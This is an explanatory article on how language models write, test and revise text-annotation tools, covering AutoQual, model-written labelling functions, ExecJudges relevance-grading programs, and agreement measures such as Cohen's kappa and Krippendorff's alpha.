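# Reliability of annotation tools written by language models

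## How a language model writes, tests and revises an annotator

Text annotation means labeling texts under a stated rule. A political scientist marks which speeches mention taxes, a shop marks which reviews complain about delivery, and a team collecting web pages to train a language model marks which pages are spam. They can then count the labels, compare them across groups or years, or use them in a regression. Social scientists call the wider practice content analysis. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (Nakamura, Tan and Yean, 2026) follows the methodologist Klaus Krippendorff in describing the aim of content analysis as "replicable and valid inferences from texts".

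Labeling texts by hand is slow and expensive, and readers are not always consistent with one another, as Fang, Garcia Bernardo and van Kesteren point out in *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026). Readers use a codebook to label more consistently. It contains written definitions and rules for deciding which label a text should get. Fang and colleagues print one that Gabrielle Martins van Jaarsveld wrote for scoring how specific a student's study goal is. "Prepare for the tutorial" scores 0. A student who names the Friday tutorial and promises to read "all the materials" gets a 1, and one who promises to read the five articles assigned for it gets a 2.

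The wording of a codebook matters a great deal. Nakamura and colleagues had three doctoral students label 100 political texts under a thin codebook, and the three agreed at only 0.27 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. With clearer definitions, explicit inclusion and exclusion rules and guidance for mixed cases, the same three people relabelled the same texts and reached 0.64. (The three coders were the paper's own authors, so part of the gain may come from meeting the texts a second time.)

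### One question, two kinds of tool

An annotator assigns the labels and can be a person, a program, or a model following a prompt. A language model that writes the program or the prompt is called the writer model.

A codebook for clothing reviews might include the question of whether a review discusses durability after long use. A review would get a 1 if the reviewer reports how well or badly the item has lasted through repeated washing, wearing or months of use. It would get a 0 otherwise, including when the reviewer only guesses how long the item will last.

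A code annotator is a program, usually made of keyword rules, patterns and counts, that assigns labels without calling a model. Here is one in four lines of Python:

```python
import re
LASTS = r"\b(after (\d+|many|several) (washes|wears|months|years)|held up|durab\w+)\b"
def annotate(text: str) -> int:
    return int(bool(re.search(LASTS, text.lower())))
```

The pattern correctly gives a 1 to "the seams held up after 30 washes". It also gives a 1 to "delivery was held up at customs" and to "looks durable, arrived today", and both labels are wrong under the codebook. It gives a 0 to "still going strong two winters on", which clearly reports long use but contains none of the listed phrases. Someone can add "going strong" and "winters" to the pattern, but it would still miss a review that says the coat is now on its second child.

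A prompt annotator is a fixed written instruction that a language model applies to each text to produce its label:

> Read the clothing review below. Answer 1 if the reviewer reports how the item has lasted after repeated washing, wearing or months of use, whether it lasted well or badly. Answer 0 if not. A guess about how long it will last counts as 0. Reply with the digit only. Review: [text]

A capable model should have no trouble with the two winters. But a model now has to read every review, and nobody can inspect the reason for a label as they can inspect a pattern.

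Both tools differ from asking a model for labels directly, for example by pasting fifty reviews into a chat window and asking which ones mention durability. That produces labels but no reusable tool. Fang and colleagues advise against using chat interfaces for research because such interfaces make it hard to process many texts systematically, control the model's settings or reproduce the result. A prompt annotator resembles the chat question in that a model reads the text, but its wording is fixed, so someone can test it on ten reviews and revise it before applying it to the other ten thousand. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) treats the model as a trained coder who follows a codebook and has no discretion.

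The two kinds of tool can differ enormously in cost. Šuppa, Vykopal and Kopčan (2026), in *Can an Agent Debug a Web Corpus?*, gave a language model a set of search and counting tools and asked it to find systematic defects in 26.5 million Slovak web documents. The model wrote rules instead of labelling the corpus itself, and the finished rules scan the whole corpus in 0.7 seconds. Having the same model classify every document would cost between about $12,000 and $90,000 per pass, depending on how one counts overhead. Šuppa and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison somewhat favours the rules, because the rules read columns that earlier processing had already computed, such as profanity counts and language scores. A rule like the durability pattern has to scan the text itself.

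The two kinds can also be combined. *Large Language Models, Machine-Assisted Cultural Analytics, and the Agentic Turn* (2026) describes using keyword matching or a small classifier to select promising texts, which then go to a model with the coding instructions. Anything the keywords miss never reaches the model, so the paper also suggests drawing a random sample from the rejected texts. For the durability question, only that sample could bring the two winters back in.

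### The loop in AutoQual

Nobody knows whether a tool works until it is run on real texts, and a growing number of systems have the language model do this testing too. One such system is AutoQual, which Lan, Feng and colleagues (2025) built to predict which online reviews readers find useful and published in the industry track of EMNLP 2025, a conference on language processing. The durability question comes from AutoQual, whose ten chosen features for clothing, shoes and jewellery include "Long-Term Performance", the discussion of an item's durability after washing, wearing or extended use.

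The writer model first invents several evaluators with different concerns, such as a critical user and a product manager, and lists the features each would look for in a review. It also reads a batch of highly rated reviews, a batch of poorly rated ones and a mixed batch, and proposes features that seem to separate good reviews from bad ones. A further prompt merges duplicates and tidies the descriptions.

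The model then labels each surviving feature CODE or PROMPT. The instructions reserve CODE for features simple and explicit enough for a Python function to measure accurately, and PROMPT for anything abstract, subjective or dependent on meaning. Review length, another of the ten clothing features, is clearly a CODE feature, while durability after long use would presumably be labeled PROMPT.

Next the model writes the tool. A code tool must be a self-contained function that takes the review as a string and returns one number. A prompt tool must ask only for a score from 1 to 10, where 1 means "low quality/absence of the feature" and 10 means high quality or strong presence. Quality and presence can conflict. A detailed complaint that a jumper fell apart in its second wash could score high because the feature is strongly present, or low because the review describes poor quality. The template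 leaves the writer model to resolve this conflict. The yes-or-no version used here avoids the problem.

In AutoQual, the model sees the feature's description but no reviews when it chooses and writes a tool. AutoQual then runs the new tool on a small sample of reviews and gives the model those reviews and the tool's outputs, along with a dedicated "validate tool" prompt. If the model decides that the tool needs refinement, it rewrites the code or the prompt. The cycle stops when the model finds the tool satisfactory or the allowed rounds run out, and the tool then labels the entire dataset.

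In outline:

```
for each feature description:
    kind = model("CODE or PROMPT?", description)
    tool = model("write this kind of tool", kind, description)
    repeat at most R times:
        outputs = run(tool, small_sample)
        verdict = model("validate tool", small_sample, outputs)
        if verdict == "satisfactory": stop repeating
        tool = model("refine", tool, verdict)
    labels[feature] = run(tool, all_reviews)
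```

In the loop Lan and colleagues describe, a tool that uses up its rounds without passing the model's check still labels the whole dataset. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp proposes the features, writes the tools and handles the rest of the agent's reasoning, while a cheaper model, qwen-plus, does the bulk labelling for prompt tools. The check is therefore self-validation, meaning that the writer model, or a copy of it, judges its own annotator's output without any outside labels. An external check is one whose result does not depend on the writer model's judgement.

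AutoQual uses outside information only after the tools are finished. It then keeps the features whose values are most informative about the reviews' actual scores, which are helpful votes on Amazon and click-through rates on Meituan, a large Chinese consumer platform. It measures this by mutual information, $I(Y;\mathbf{f})$, which is how much knowing a feature's values $\mathbf{f}$ reduces uncertainty about the score $Y$. After picking the first feature, it repeatedly adds the one that contributes the most information beyond those already chosen, until it has ten. At each step it keeps the five best partial sets. The model then proposes new features based on the selected ones, and the search runs again.

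### What AutoQual's experiments measured

Lan and colleagues tested the ten chosen features by feeding them into a plain linear regression and comparing its predictions with the real scores. They used 2,000 reviews from each of four Amazon categories and 20,000 restaurant reviews from Meituan, and averaged the results of five runs. They measured the match with Spearman's rank correlation, which is 1 when the predicted order matches the true order exactly and 0 when the two are unrelated.

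The features did well overall. On Meituan they scored 0.566, level with a text-embedding model that the researchers fine-tuned for the task. They scored higher than that model on groceries (0.719 to 0.677) but much lower on clothing (0.628 to 0.782), the category the durability feature comes from. The paper's case study of the clothing features explains why embeddings lag behind AutoQual, even though the embeddings did better in that category. Combining features and embeddings gave the best correlation in all five datasets, so the features carry information that the embeddings lack.

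Asking a model directly for a quality score worked very poorly. With no examples, the correlations ranged from −0.04 to 0.13, and twenty examples hardly helped. Lan and colleagues conclude that AutoQual's strength comes from its structure rather than from the underlying model's ability. That conclusion seems premature, because the regression learned how much weight to give each feature from a large set of real scores, while the model asked directly saw at most twenty. A model could understand reviews well and still rank them differently from Amazon's customers because it doesn't know how Amazon's votes are distributed.

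In ablation experiments, which remove one component at a time, the average correlation fell by 0.034 without the invented evaluators, by 0.054 without the comparison of good and bad reviews, and by 0.017 without the memory that lets the model reflect on earlier features.

In a live test between 18 January and 7 February 2025, Meituan added features from AutoQual to the model that ranks its reviews and compared users who got the new ranking with users who did not. Browsing time rose by 1.42%, reviews viewed per user by 0.79%, and the share of review readers who went on to buy by 0.27%. These gains are the combined effect of seven features. Five came from AutoQual, including informativeness and actionable advice, and the team added two by hand: that the review is not promotional copy and that no AI wrote it.

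This evidence concerns whether the features are useful, not directly whether the tools measure what they are named for. The paper does not compare the tools' labels with labels from people. It also has no ablation that removes the validation step, so readers cannot tell whether the tools would have been worse without it. Lan and colleagues write that the agent "can" build each tool through the cycle, but they do not report the sample size, the limit on rounds, or how often the model asked for a revision. The appendix prints the prompts for choosing and writing a tool but omits the one for validating it. The code is public and may include that prompt, but the prompt alone would not show how well the check works.

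AutoQual could accept a tool that measures the wrong thing. Suppose the durability prompt in practice gives high scores to any long, careful review. Such reviews collect helpful votes, so the feature would have high mutual information with the votes, the search would select it, and the regression would predict well. Every number in the paper would look just as good as if the prompt measured durability. Predicting an outcome is a weak test of meaning, and AutoQual's only check on meaning is the model's own verdict, which may or may not be reliable.

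### What else could tell the loop that something is wrong

Other systems put different things in the place where AutoQual puts that verdict. There are five main candidates.

1. *Runtime errors and other mechanical checks.* The code crashes, or a tool meant to return 0 or 1 returns "maybe". These checks cost almost nothing and need no judgement, but they catch only labels that are wrong in form. *Auto-Features* (2026), a corpus in which a model links phrases to lists of car features, required every link to point to a feature on the list and every marked phrase to occur in the text. The tests caught 3 invented links in 10,928 records. A link to the wrong feature on the list would pass, and so does the pattern rule's 0 for the two winters.

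2. *The writer model's own verdict.* This is AutoQual's choice. It can concern meaning, which a crash report cannot, and it is available for any text at any hour. It is also the opinion of the system that wrote the tool.

3. *Another model's verdict.* A second model may notice what the first overlooked. *Annotrace* (2026), a workbench for labelling the steps that AI agents take, reports that two models labelling the same six runs agreed on 91% of 22 answers. That is 20 answers out of 22, too few to build much on, and agreement between models leaves open whether a person would agree with either. The danger is a shared error: a mistake that the annotator and its checker both make on the same text, so that they agree and are both wrong. Disagreement is easier to use. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 models label texts from 14 political science studies and found the models far more divided on the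 texts that also divided their human coders. A split among models is thus a decent pointer to texts that somebody should read.

4. *Human labels.* People read a sample, and someone compares their labels with the tool's. Šuppa and colleagues did this for their Slovak rules, with a native speaker labelling documents without knowing which rule had selected them. Six of the seven rules held up, with between 53% and 100% of the selected documents defective. The seventh was meant to catch a farm of machine-translated pages, and only 1 of its 14 labelled documents was defective, no more than in a random sample of the corpus. The model had written that rule and recorded it as a finding. It took the speaker's labels to sink it.

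5. *An outcome in the world.* Votes, clicks, sales or exam grades show whether the labels are related to something people care about. AutoQual uses votes and clicks to choose among finished tools, and one could equally feed them back into the writing of each tool. Such data often exist in bulk without anyone paying for annotation. They apply to the labels as a set, though, and cannot identify the review that the tool got wrong.

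*Auto-Features* recommends first having the model redo a sample of the human task under the same conditions, and giving it a larger role only once it agrees with people as well as they agree with each other.

### Measuring agreement

Suppose a person and the pattern rule each label the same 100 clothing reviews for durability after long use. The figures are invented, but the proportions are not unusual for a feature that few texts have.

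| | Person: 1 | Person: 0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule: 1 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Rule: 0 | 6 | 88 | 94 |
| Total | 10 | 90 | 100 |

The person's labels are the reference labels here, meaning simply the labels against which someone scores an annotator, whoever made them.

Accuracy is the share of texts on which the two agree, which here is (4 + 88) / 100, or 92%. That is only two percentage points higher than the 90% that a rule returning 0 for every review would score.

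Precision is the share of the rule's 1s that are right, 4 out of 6 or 67%. Recall is the share of the true 1s that the rule finds, 4 out of 10 or 40%. The two customs-style mistakes lower precision, and the six missed reviews like "two winters on" lower recall. Precision is much easier to check, because that takes reading only the six flagged reviews, while finding the misses takes reading the other 94. Šuppa and colleagues had labels mainly for documents that their rules had selected, and they say they do not know the recall of any rule. Recall is also unknown in a loop where the checker sees only the texts a rule has flagged.

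Cohen's kappa corrects accuracy for the agreement that would arise by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement, 0.92. The expected agreement $p_e$ is what two annotators would reach if each kept its own share of 1s and 0s but handed them out at random. The rule says 1 for 6% of reviews and the person for 10%, so both would say 1 on 0.06 × 0.10 = 0.006 of them. Both would say 0 on 0.94 × 0.90 = 0.846. That makes $p_e$ = 0.852, and

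$$\kappa = \frac{0.92 - 0.852}{1 - 0.852} = \frac{0.068}{0.148} \approx 0.46$$

The rule's kappa is a little under 0.5, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The rule that always returns 0 has a kappa of exactly 0, although it is 90% accurate.

Krippendorff's alpha does the same job from the side of disagreement:

$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{\text{observed disagreement}}{\text{disagreement expected by chance}}$$

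It estimates chance agreement from all the annotators' labels pooled together. For the table above, it is also 0.46. Its advantage is that it works with more than two annotators, with missing labels, and with ordered labels, where small disagreements should count for less than large ones.

A small example from Fang and colleagues illustrates the last point. A model and experts each scored the same ten student dialogues for goal specificity from 0 to 2, and they agreed on three. If the scores are treated as unordered categories, kappa is about −0.03, slightly worse than chance. But all seven disagreements were by a single point, and alpha for numerical scores takes the size of disagreements into account. The average squared difference was 0.7, and shuffling the twenty scores would give an expected 0.9, so alpha is 1 − 0.7/0.9, or about 0.22, which is better than kappa but still poor. The raw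 pairs are more useful here, because only they show that the model scored too high in all seven cases. It had been rewarding goals for being measurable and actionable as well as specific. After revising the prompt, Fang and colleagues eventually reached an alpha of 0.89.

Rare labels make these numbers hard to interpret with human annotators too. In four of the 14 studies that Nakamura and colleagues replicated, fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. In each of these, their three coders agreed on more than 85% of the texts, yet alpha stayed below 0.45. The study on commercial issues had 90% agreement and an alpha of 0.37. They note that with only 100 texts, changing one label can change alpha a lot. Durability after long use is similarly rare, appearing in ten reviews out of a hundred. Judging an alpha of 0.46 between rule and person therefore requires a second person to label the same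 reviews. It would be a bad result if two people following the codebook reached 0.85, but about as good as could be hoped for if they reached only 0.45.

### Reliability and validity

Kappa and alpha are usually called measures of reliability, which in the technical sense means consistency. *Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* adopts a definition of reliability as the extent to which a procedure yields the same results on repeated trials. This is narrower than the everyday sense, in which a reliable tool is a good one. Validity is whether the procedure measures what it is meant to measure.

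The pattern rule is perfectly reliable in this sense, because it gives "still going strong two winters on" a 0 every time it runs. Nakamura and colleagues use keyword counting as an example of a procedure that anyone can replicate exactly but that typically fails to capture the concept. They see a tension here, because moving towards holistic judgement brings a measure closer to the concept but leaves more to the individual reader.

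A prompt annotator may label the same text inconsistently. Fang and colleagues warn that a model's outputs can vary slightly between runs, even with a fixed seed and the setting that minimises randomness. Outputs can also vary with changes in the prompt's wording that should make no difference. *What Is Actually Being Annotated?* (2026) proposes measuring this by writing several prompts that mean the same thing, labelling the texts with each, and computing how often the labels agree. If "reports how the item has lasted" and "describes how the garment has held up" produce different labels for the same reviews, the labels depend partly on the prompt's wording.

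High agreement of that kind shows only that the labels are stable. The model in the goal-setting example might well have given the same over-generous scores under every paraphrase. Fang and colleagues link the distinction between reliability and validity to two kinds of error. Random error scatters labels in no particular direction and lowers reliability, while systematic error shifts them in the same direction each time and threatens validity. Collecting more texts does not reduce systematic error.

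No single coefficient measures validity, so it has to be judged from accumulated evidence. Comparison with careful human labels is one important part of that evidence, though the humans can also be wrong, and a text can support two readings. In a loop like AutoQual's, the writer model can miss a validity problem when it checks its own tool. If it understands "durability after long use" to include guesses about the future, it will write a prompt that accepts "these boots will last for ever" from a reviewer whose boots arrived yesterday. It will then find nothing wrong when it reads the sample, because it is applying the same understanding. Only a check that doesn't depend on that understanding, such as review by a person who has read the codebook, can reveal the error.

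## Annotators written as code

Few questions about a text can be answered by checking for a single pattern. The durability rule runs almost instantly, but in the invented example it missed six of the ten reviews it was meant to find. The usual remedy is to write many small rules, each of which labels only the texts that contain its kind of evidence, and combine their labels.

### Labelling functions

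A labelling function is a small rule that gives a text a label or abstains. Lam, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Exploration and Exploitation of Label Functions for Automated Data Annotation*, write it as a mapping

$$\lambda: \mathcal{X} \to \mathcal{Y} \cup \{\bot\}$$

where $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of possible texts, $\mathcal{Y}$ is the set of labels and $\bot$ means that the function abstains. Abstaining is different from returning 0. The durability rule returned 0 for "still going strong two winters on", which amounts to a statement that the review does not report long use. A labelling function with the same pattern would return $\bot$ and leave the question open.

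Running $m$ functions on $N$ texts produces a label matrix $L$ with a row for each text and a column for each function, so that $L_{i,j} = \lambda_j(x_i)$. For the durability question, $\lambda_1$ returns 1 for phrases like "after 30 washes", $\lambda_2$ returns 1 for "held up" or any word starting with "durab", and $\lambda_3$ returns 0 for "arrived today".

| Review | $\lambda_1$ | $\lambda_2$ | $\lambda_3$ | Codebook |
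|---|---|---|---|---|
| the seams held up after 30 washes | 1 | 1 | ⊥ | 1 |
| looks durable, arrived today | ⊥ | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| delivery was held up at customs | ⊥ | 1 | ⊥ | 0 |
| still going strong two winters on | ⊥ | ⊥ | ⊥ | 1 |

A function's coverage is the share of texts on which it does not abstain, so $\lambda_2$ covers three quarters of these reviews and the other two functions cover a quarter each. The coverage of the whole set is the share of texts that get at least one label, which is also three quarters here. $\lambda_2$ has the highest coverage of the three functions, but two of its three labels are wrong.

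### Estimating accuracy from agreement

The second review has one vote for each label, so a majority vote cannot settle it. A label model is meant to improve on this by giving more weight to the more accurate functions. It estimates each function's accuracy from how often the functions agree, without any correct labels. With three functions, this takes only a little algebra.

Code the two labels as +1 and −1. Suppose that all three functions label every text, that each is equally accurate on both classes, and that their errors are independent. If function $i$ is right with probability $p_i$, let $a_i = 2p_i - 1$, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfection. The product $\lambda_i\lambda_j$ is +1 when two functions agree and −1 when they disagree, and its average over all texts is

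$$E[\lambda_i\lambda_j] = a_i a_j$$

Anyone can compute the left side from the label matrix. Three functions make three pairs, which is enough to solve for the three unknowns:

$$a_1 = \sqrt{\frac{E[\lambda_1\lambda_2]\;E[\lambda_1\lambda_3]}{E[\lambda_2\lambda_3]}}$$

Taking the positive root assumes that the functions do better than guessing. If the true accuracies are 90%, 80% and 70%, the pairs will agree on 74%, 66% and 62% of texts, which makes the three averages 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. The formula then gives $a_1 = \sqrt{0.48 \times 0.32 / 0.24} = 0.8$, which corresponds to the correct accuracy of 90%.

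Now suppose functions 2 and 3 are near-copies. For example, one might match "durable" and the other "will last". Each is 70% accurate, and they agree with each other on 95% of texts. Function 1 is still 90% accurate, and its errors are still independent of theirs.

| | True accuracy | Estimated accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Function 1 | 90% | 67% |
| Function 2 | 70% | 97% |
| Function 3 | 70% | 97% |

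The estimates rank the functions in the wrong order. Functions 2 and 3 are near-copies that agree so often that the formula rates them as excellent, and it rates function 1 as poor because it often disagrees with them. The combined labels follow functions 2 and 3 wherever those two agree, and are about 72% correct, while function 1 alone would have been 90% correct.

More text doesn't help, because there are still only three agreement rates and the correlation between functions 2 and 3 is now a fourth unknown. Some label models, such as the widely used Snorkel, can also estimate correlations, but they need more functions or further assumptions. We should expect correlation when a single model writes all the functions from a single task description.

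Lam and colleagues compared five ways of combining the same functions. One of them, FlyingSquid, builds on triplets like the one above and assumes independence. On Massive, a set of user requests with 18 classes, a classifier trained on FlyingSquid's labels reached an F1 score of 0.490, compared with 0.618 for majority voting. (F1 combines precision and recall, and 1 is perfect.) More elaborate methods do sometimes help. On financial comments, a different label model, Dawid-Skene, scored 0.619 and majority voting 0.561. Going from 20 to 40 functions of each type on Massive raised coverage to nearly 100% but lowered the quality of the labels. Lam and colleagues attribute this to "spurious consensus" among correlated or poor functions.

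### From experts' rules to filtered ones

Ratner and colleagues introduced this approach in 2016 and called it data programming. Experts wrote the functions, a label model combined their outputs, and an ordinary classifier was trained on the combined labels. Writing the functions was still slow because experts had to collect keywords and debug patterns by hand.

*ScriptoriumWS* (Huang, Cao and colleagues, 2025; first presented at a workshop in 2023) used Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, to write labeling functions and compared them with expert-written ones on six datasets. Coverage rose sharply, from 40.5% to 100% on text-message spam, where the combined labels also improved a great deal. But with the simplest prompt, Codex's functions were on average less accurate than the experts' on four of the six datasets. On YouTube comments, their average accuracy was 65%, compared with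 83% for the experts' functions.

One of the printed functions helps to explain both results. It marks a YouTube comment as spam if it contains "subscribe", "like", "share", "comment" or "watch", and marks everything else as not spam, so "I like this song" is labeled spam. The prompt told Codex to return −1 when a comment could not be decided, but the function never does, which is the only reason it has full coverage. Huang and colleagues also found more conflicts among the generated functions but were not concerned, since the label model resolves them. That view is reasonable if the errors are independent but rather optimistic otherwise.

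*Can Large Language Models Design Accurate Label Functions?* (Guan, Chen and Koudas, 2023) presents DataSculpt, a system that shows a language model one unlabelled text at a time and asks for a label and a few keywords that justify it. Each keyword of up to three words becomes a function that assigns the label to texts containing the keyword and abstains on the rest. With GPT-3.5, the functions were on average more accurate than those written by experts on film reviews, Yelp reviews, news topics and question types. On three medical and chemical datasets, their average accuracy stayed below 70%. In one case, the model misread "will never come again" as positive and proposed "come again" as a sign of a positive review, which is a decent rule in general but wrong for that text.

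DataSculpt discards functions that are malformed, nearly duplicate an existing one, or are less than 60% accurate on a labelled validation set. The accuracy test is weaker than the threshold suggests, because a function that matches nothing in the validation set passes automatically and others can be tested on very few examples. On YouTube, the average function covers about 2.5% of comments and the validation set has 120, so a typical function is tested on about three comments.

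With Alchemist (2024), Huang and colleagues returned to having a language model write whole programs from a task description. They claim in the paper's title that the resulting labels are 500 times cheaper than a language model's. Lam and colleagues print part of an Alchemist program for Yelp reviews, which searches for phrases such as "amazing", "rude staff" and "terrible". They also give a review that none of Alchemist's functions covered. The reviewer had learned from the owner that the place was no longer open to the public, and wondered why the storefront still displayed opening hours. The reviewer is clearly annoyed but uses none of the listed phrases.

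Lam and colleagues built the EXPONA system to try to fix both the shallow rules and the weak filtering. It starts from a small set of correct labels, usually about 1.5% of the data, and generates three kinds of functions. GPT-4.1 writes the surface functions, which are keyword programs like those described so far. The other two kinds are small classifiers, with structural functions trained on word frequencies and semantic functions on text embeddings. These classifiers abstain when their confidence falls below a threshold, which the system picks to favour precision heavily over coverage.

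EXPONA then scores every function on the labelled set. It drops any function whose accuracy is below 90% of the best in its category, applies a looser threshold across all categories, and generates more functions until each category has 20. Snorkel combines the remaining functions.

EXPONA covered an average of 98.9% of texts across 11 datasets. Lam and colleagues measure label quality as coverage multiplied by F1. On news topics, EXPONA scored 0.871, compared with 0.575 for Alchemist and 0.467 for DataSculpt. On financial comments, EXPONA scored 0.623, Alchemist 0.570 and DataSculpt 0.275.

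It is harder to say how much of this is due to the model's rules. The labelled set is valuable by itself: a plain classifier trained only on those labels scored 0.808 on news topics, well above both rivals. For classifying medical abstracts, it did exactly as well as a classifier trained on all of EXPONA's labels. But on financial comments, the surface functions alone reached 0.615, close to the full system's 0.630 in the same experiment, so the model-written rules accounted for most of the performance there. The filter's own contribution was modest. On Massive, its strictest useful setting raised the final classifier's F1 from 0.582 to 0.605, while the running time grew from about 7 minutes to about 100.

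EXPONA also uses the same labelled set to train the structural and semantic functions and then to choose which of them to keep. For YouTube, that set contains 18 comments. Training a classifier on some of those comments and then scoring it on all 18 will overstate its performance.

### ExecJudges

*Can Programs Replace LLM Judges?* (Agichtein, Dhole and colleagues, 2026) reports a much fuller test of model-written code. Its system, ExecJudges, writes new programs for each search query to grade how well a passage answers it. There are plenty of human labels to compare with, because trained assessors at NIST, the US standards institute, have graded passages like these for many years in an evaluation series called TREC.

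The writer model is Claude Opus 5.5. For each query it receives:

- the query itself, with the longer description of what counts as relevant where one exists
- the official grading guidelines, word for word
- the usual share of passages at each grade
- one graded passage per grade from each of three other queries
- five ungraded passages from the pool to be labelled
- a list of permitted libraries and operations

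In the basic version it never sees a grade for the query at hand. It writes a Python program that answers four yes-or-no questions about every passage. Is the passage on the subject of the query? Does it contain some answer? Does it contain the exact answer? Is it mainly about the query? The prompt tells the writer to count an answer as yes only on explicit evidence. A fixed formula outside the program turns the answers into a grade:

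```
if not on_subject:                  grade = 0
elif not some_answer:               grade = 1
elif exact_answer and dedicated:    grade = 3
else:                               grade = 2
```

Two of the collections use grades from 0 to 2 and two questions instead of four. In a side experiment, programs that returned only "relevant" or "irrelevant" agreed with NIST much less than programs that returned four answers, but programs that returned a grade directly did about as well as those with four answers.

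The system runs each program on test passages in a sandbox without network access or model calls. If the program crashes or breaks the rules on permitted tools, the writer gets one chance to repair it. This external check covers only whether the code runs within those rules, and no model or human judges the grades at this stage.

The writer produces three programs independently from the same prompt. The final label is the mean of their grades, rounded down. For the query "when was the salvation army founded", all three programs gave a 3 to a passage that says William Booth founded the Salvation Army in London in 1865. A passage about its military-style command structure got 1, 0 and 1. The mean of 0.67 rounds down to 0, which is also the grade NIST's assessor had given.

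The prompt for a second version, ExecJudges-L, also includes graded passages for the query itself, usually 16. Agichtein and colleagues compared both versions with direct grading by Claude Sonnet 5.5, which graded up to 100 passages per request. The table shows each method's agreement with the NIST grades, measured by Krippendorff's alpha.

| Collection | Programs, no labels | Sonnet, no labels | Programs, 16 labels | Sonnet, 16 labels |
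|---|---|---|---|---|
| DL 2019 | 0.613 | 0.559 | 0.756 | 0.626 |
| DL 2020 | 0.483 | 0.496 | 0.649 | 0.531 |
| DL 2021 | 0.653 | 0.635 | 0.750 | 0.713 |
| DL 2022 | 0.549 | 0.542 | 0.702 | 0.591 |
| DL 2023 | 0.490 | 0.538 | 0.607 | 0.604 |
| Robust04 | 0.392 | 0.482 | 0.424 | 0.473 |
| TREC-COVID | 0.508 | 0.679 | 0.626 | 0.678 |

The DL collections contain web passages and short queries. Many of the figures, including most of Sonnet's, come from single separate runs. Agichtein and colleagues treat gaps below 0.04 as ties in any comparison that involves such a run.

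Without labels, the programs roughly match Sonnet on the first four collections, a strong result for code that mostly matches words. However, the team developed its prompts on DL 2019 and DL 2020 and redesigned the method after a pilot on DL 2021. The team also compared the programs with Sonnet grading one passage at a time on three collections that played no part in the design. The programs without labels did significantly worse on all three, scoring 0.513 against Sonnet's 0.577 on DL 2022, 0.367 against 0.500 on Robust04, and 0.496 against 0.693 on TREC-COVID.

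With 16 labels, the programs do better on DL 2019 to DL 2022, equally well on DL 2023, and still worse on Robust04 and TREC-COVID. Those two collections have longer documents and detailed descriptions of what counts as relevant, and only 3.5% of the documents in Robust04 are relevant. Rounding grades down causes part of the loss without labels. It helped on the collections used for development, where single programs graded too high. On TREC-COVID they graded too low, and rounding to the nearest grade would have raised alpha from 0.508 to 0.576.

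In all seven collections, the programs also beat small classifiers trained on the same 16 labels. Classifiers trained on far more labels do better than the programs. In another team's published test on DL 2020, classifiers trained on 64 to 256 labels per query reached 0.81 to 0.88 on a two-grade version of alpha, compared with 0.674 for the programs with 16 labels.

Test collections exist to compare search engines, so Agichtein and colleagues also ranked the competing systems under each set of labels. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings are identical, was between 0.87 and 0.91 without labels and between 0.93 and 0.94 with 16. Among the ten best systems of DL 2022, it was 0.24 without labels and 0.69 with 16. The programs' labels are good enough to tell strong systems from weak ones, but not to rank the strongest reliably.

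### Cost, the writer model and the choice of labels

Writing the programs costs between $0.17 and $0.49 per query, with or without the 16 labels, and running them costs almost nothing. Sonnet's cost rises with every passage, so the programs become cheaper at somewhere between 200 and 350 documents per query. The pools in the DL experiments were often smaller than that. In those experiments, Sonnet without labels cost $0.05 to $0.09 per query, and the programs cost $0.17 or $0.18.

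The method needs a strong model to write the programs. When the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B wrote them from the same prompts, alpha fell to 0.486, 0.393 and 0.344 on the first three collections, and adding 16 labels raised it only to 0.521, 0.467 and 0.438. Its programs gave grades that were too low. Each query also needed its own program, since one program shared by all queries scored between −0.09 and 0.12.

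The choice of labelled passages mattered more than their number. Four labels, one for each grade, raised alpha by 0.054 to 0.104. Labelling the three passages that best matched the query's words hardly changed alpha, because those passages don't cover all the grades. In one experiment the writer received 64 labels per query, of which fewer than five on average were relevant. The resulting programs scored 0.33 to 0.38 on the two-grade alpha, below the 0.50 of programs written without labels, apparently because the writer had learned that relevant passages were rare.

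Picking an equal number of passages from every grade weakens the main result for ExecJudges-L, because someone has to know the grades already. Agichtein and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their figures as showing how much a given number of labels can help. A team starting with an unlabelled pool would probably gain less.

They also tried four ways of using labelled errors to correct the system:

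1. The writer revised the shared code that turns answers into grades, learning from 57 queries. Over four rounds, alpha on 37 other queries changed by between −0.014 and +0.003.
2. The writer revised the guidance in its own prompt. The only revision that stayed within the length limit lowered alpha by 0.010.
3. The writer revised each program after seeing its mistakes on the 16 labelled passages. Errors on those passages fell from 9–12% to 3–4%. On all other passages, alpha changed by +0.002, −0.005 and +0.006.
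4. The writer derived written guidelines from ten graded queries per year. These lowered alpha on other queries by 0.017 in one year and 0.037 in another.

The third attempt is the most informative, because someone who checked only the 16 passages would have seen errors fall by more than half.

### The errors that code makes

One DL 2022 query is about the meaning of cold bridging, a builder's term for heat escaping where insulation has a gap. A passage in the pool explains it well: "Think of anything in your wall that's not insulation as a bridge." NIST's assessor and Sonnet both gave the passage a 2. ExecJudges gave it a 0 because every program searches for "cold bridge", "heat bridge" or "thermal bridge", and the passage contains none of these phrases. Adding 16 labels did not correct the score.

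Code annotators typically fail when a text says the right thing in words that nobody listed. The annoyed Yelp reviewer and the coat that lasted two winters are examples of this. On DL 2019 and DL 2020, the programs without labels gave a 0 to more than a quarter of the passages that NIST had given the top grade. Sonnet, grading one passage at a time, gave a 0 to 24% and 17% of them, respectively, so the passages may have been hard or NIST's grades generous. Four queries in each year accounted for at least 90% of the programs' misses. A list that lacks a phrase fails on every passage that depends on it.

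A list can also define the subject too narrowly. For a query about what a family advocate does, the programs accepted mainly passages that named family or parent advocates and rejected a passage on child advocates that NIST had graded 2. This query accounted for 31 of the 149 serious misses that Agichtein and colleagues counted for ExecJudges on DL 2022.

The labelled passages for the query included some about victim and nurse advocates, with a grade of 2. The programs written with those labels also accepted the passages about child advocates.

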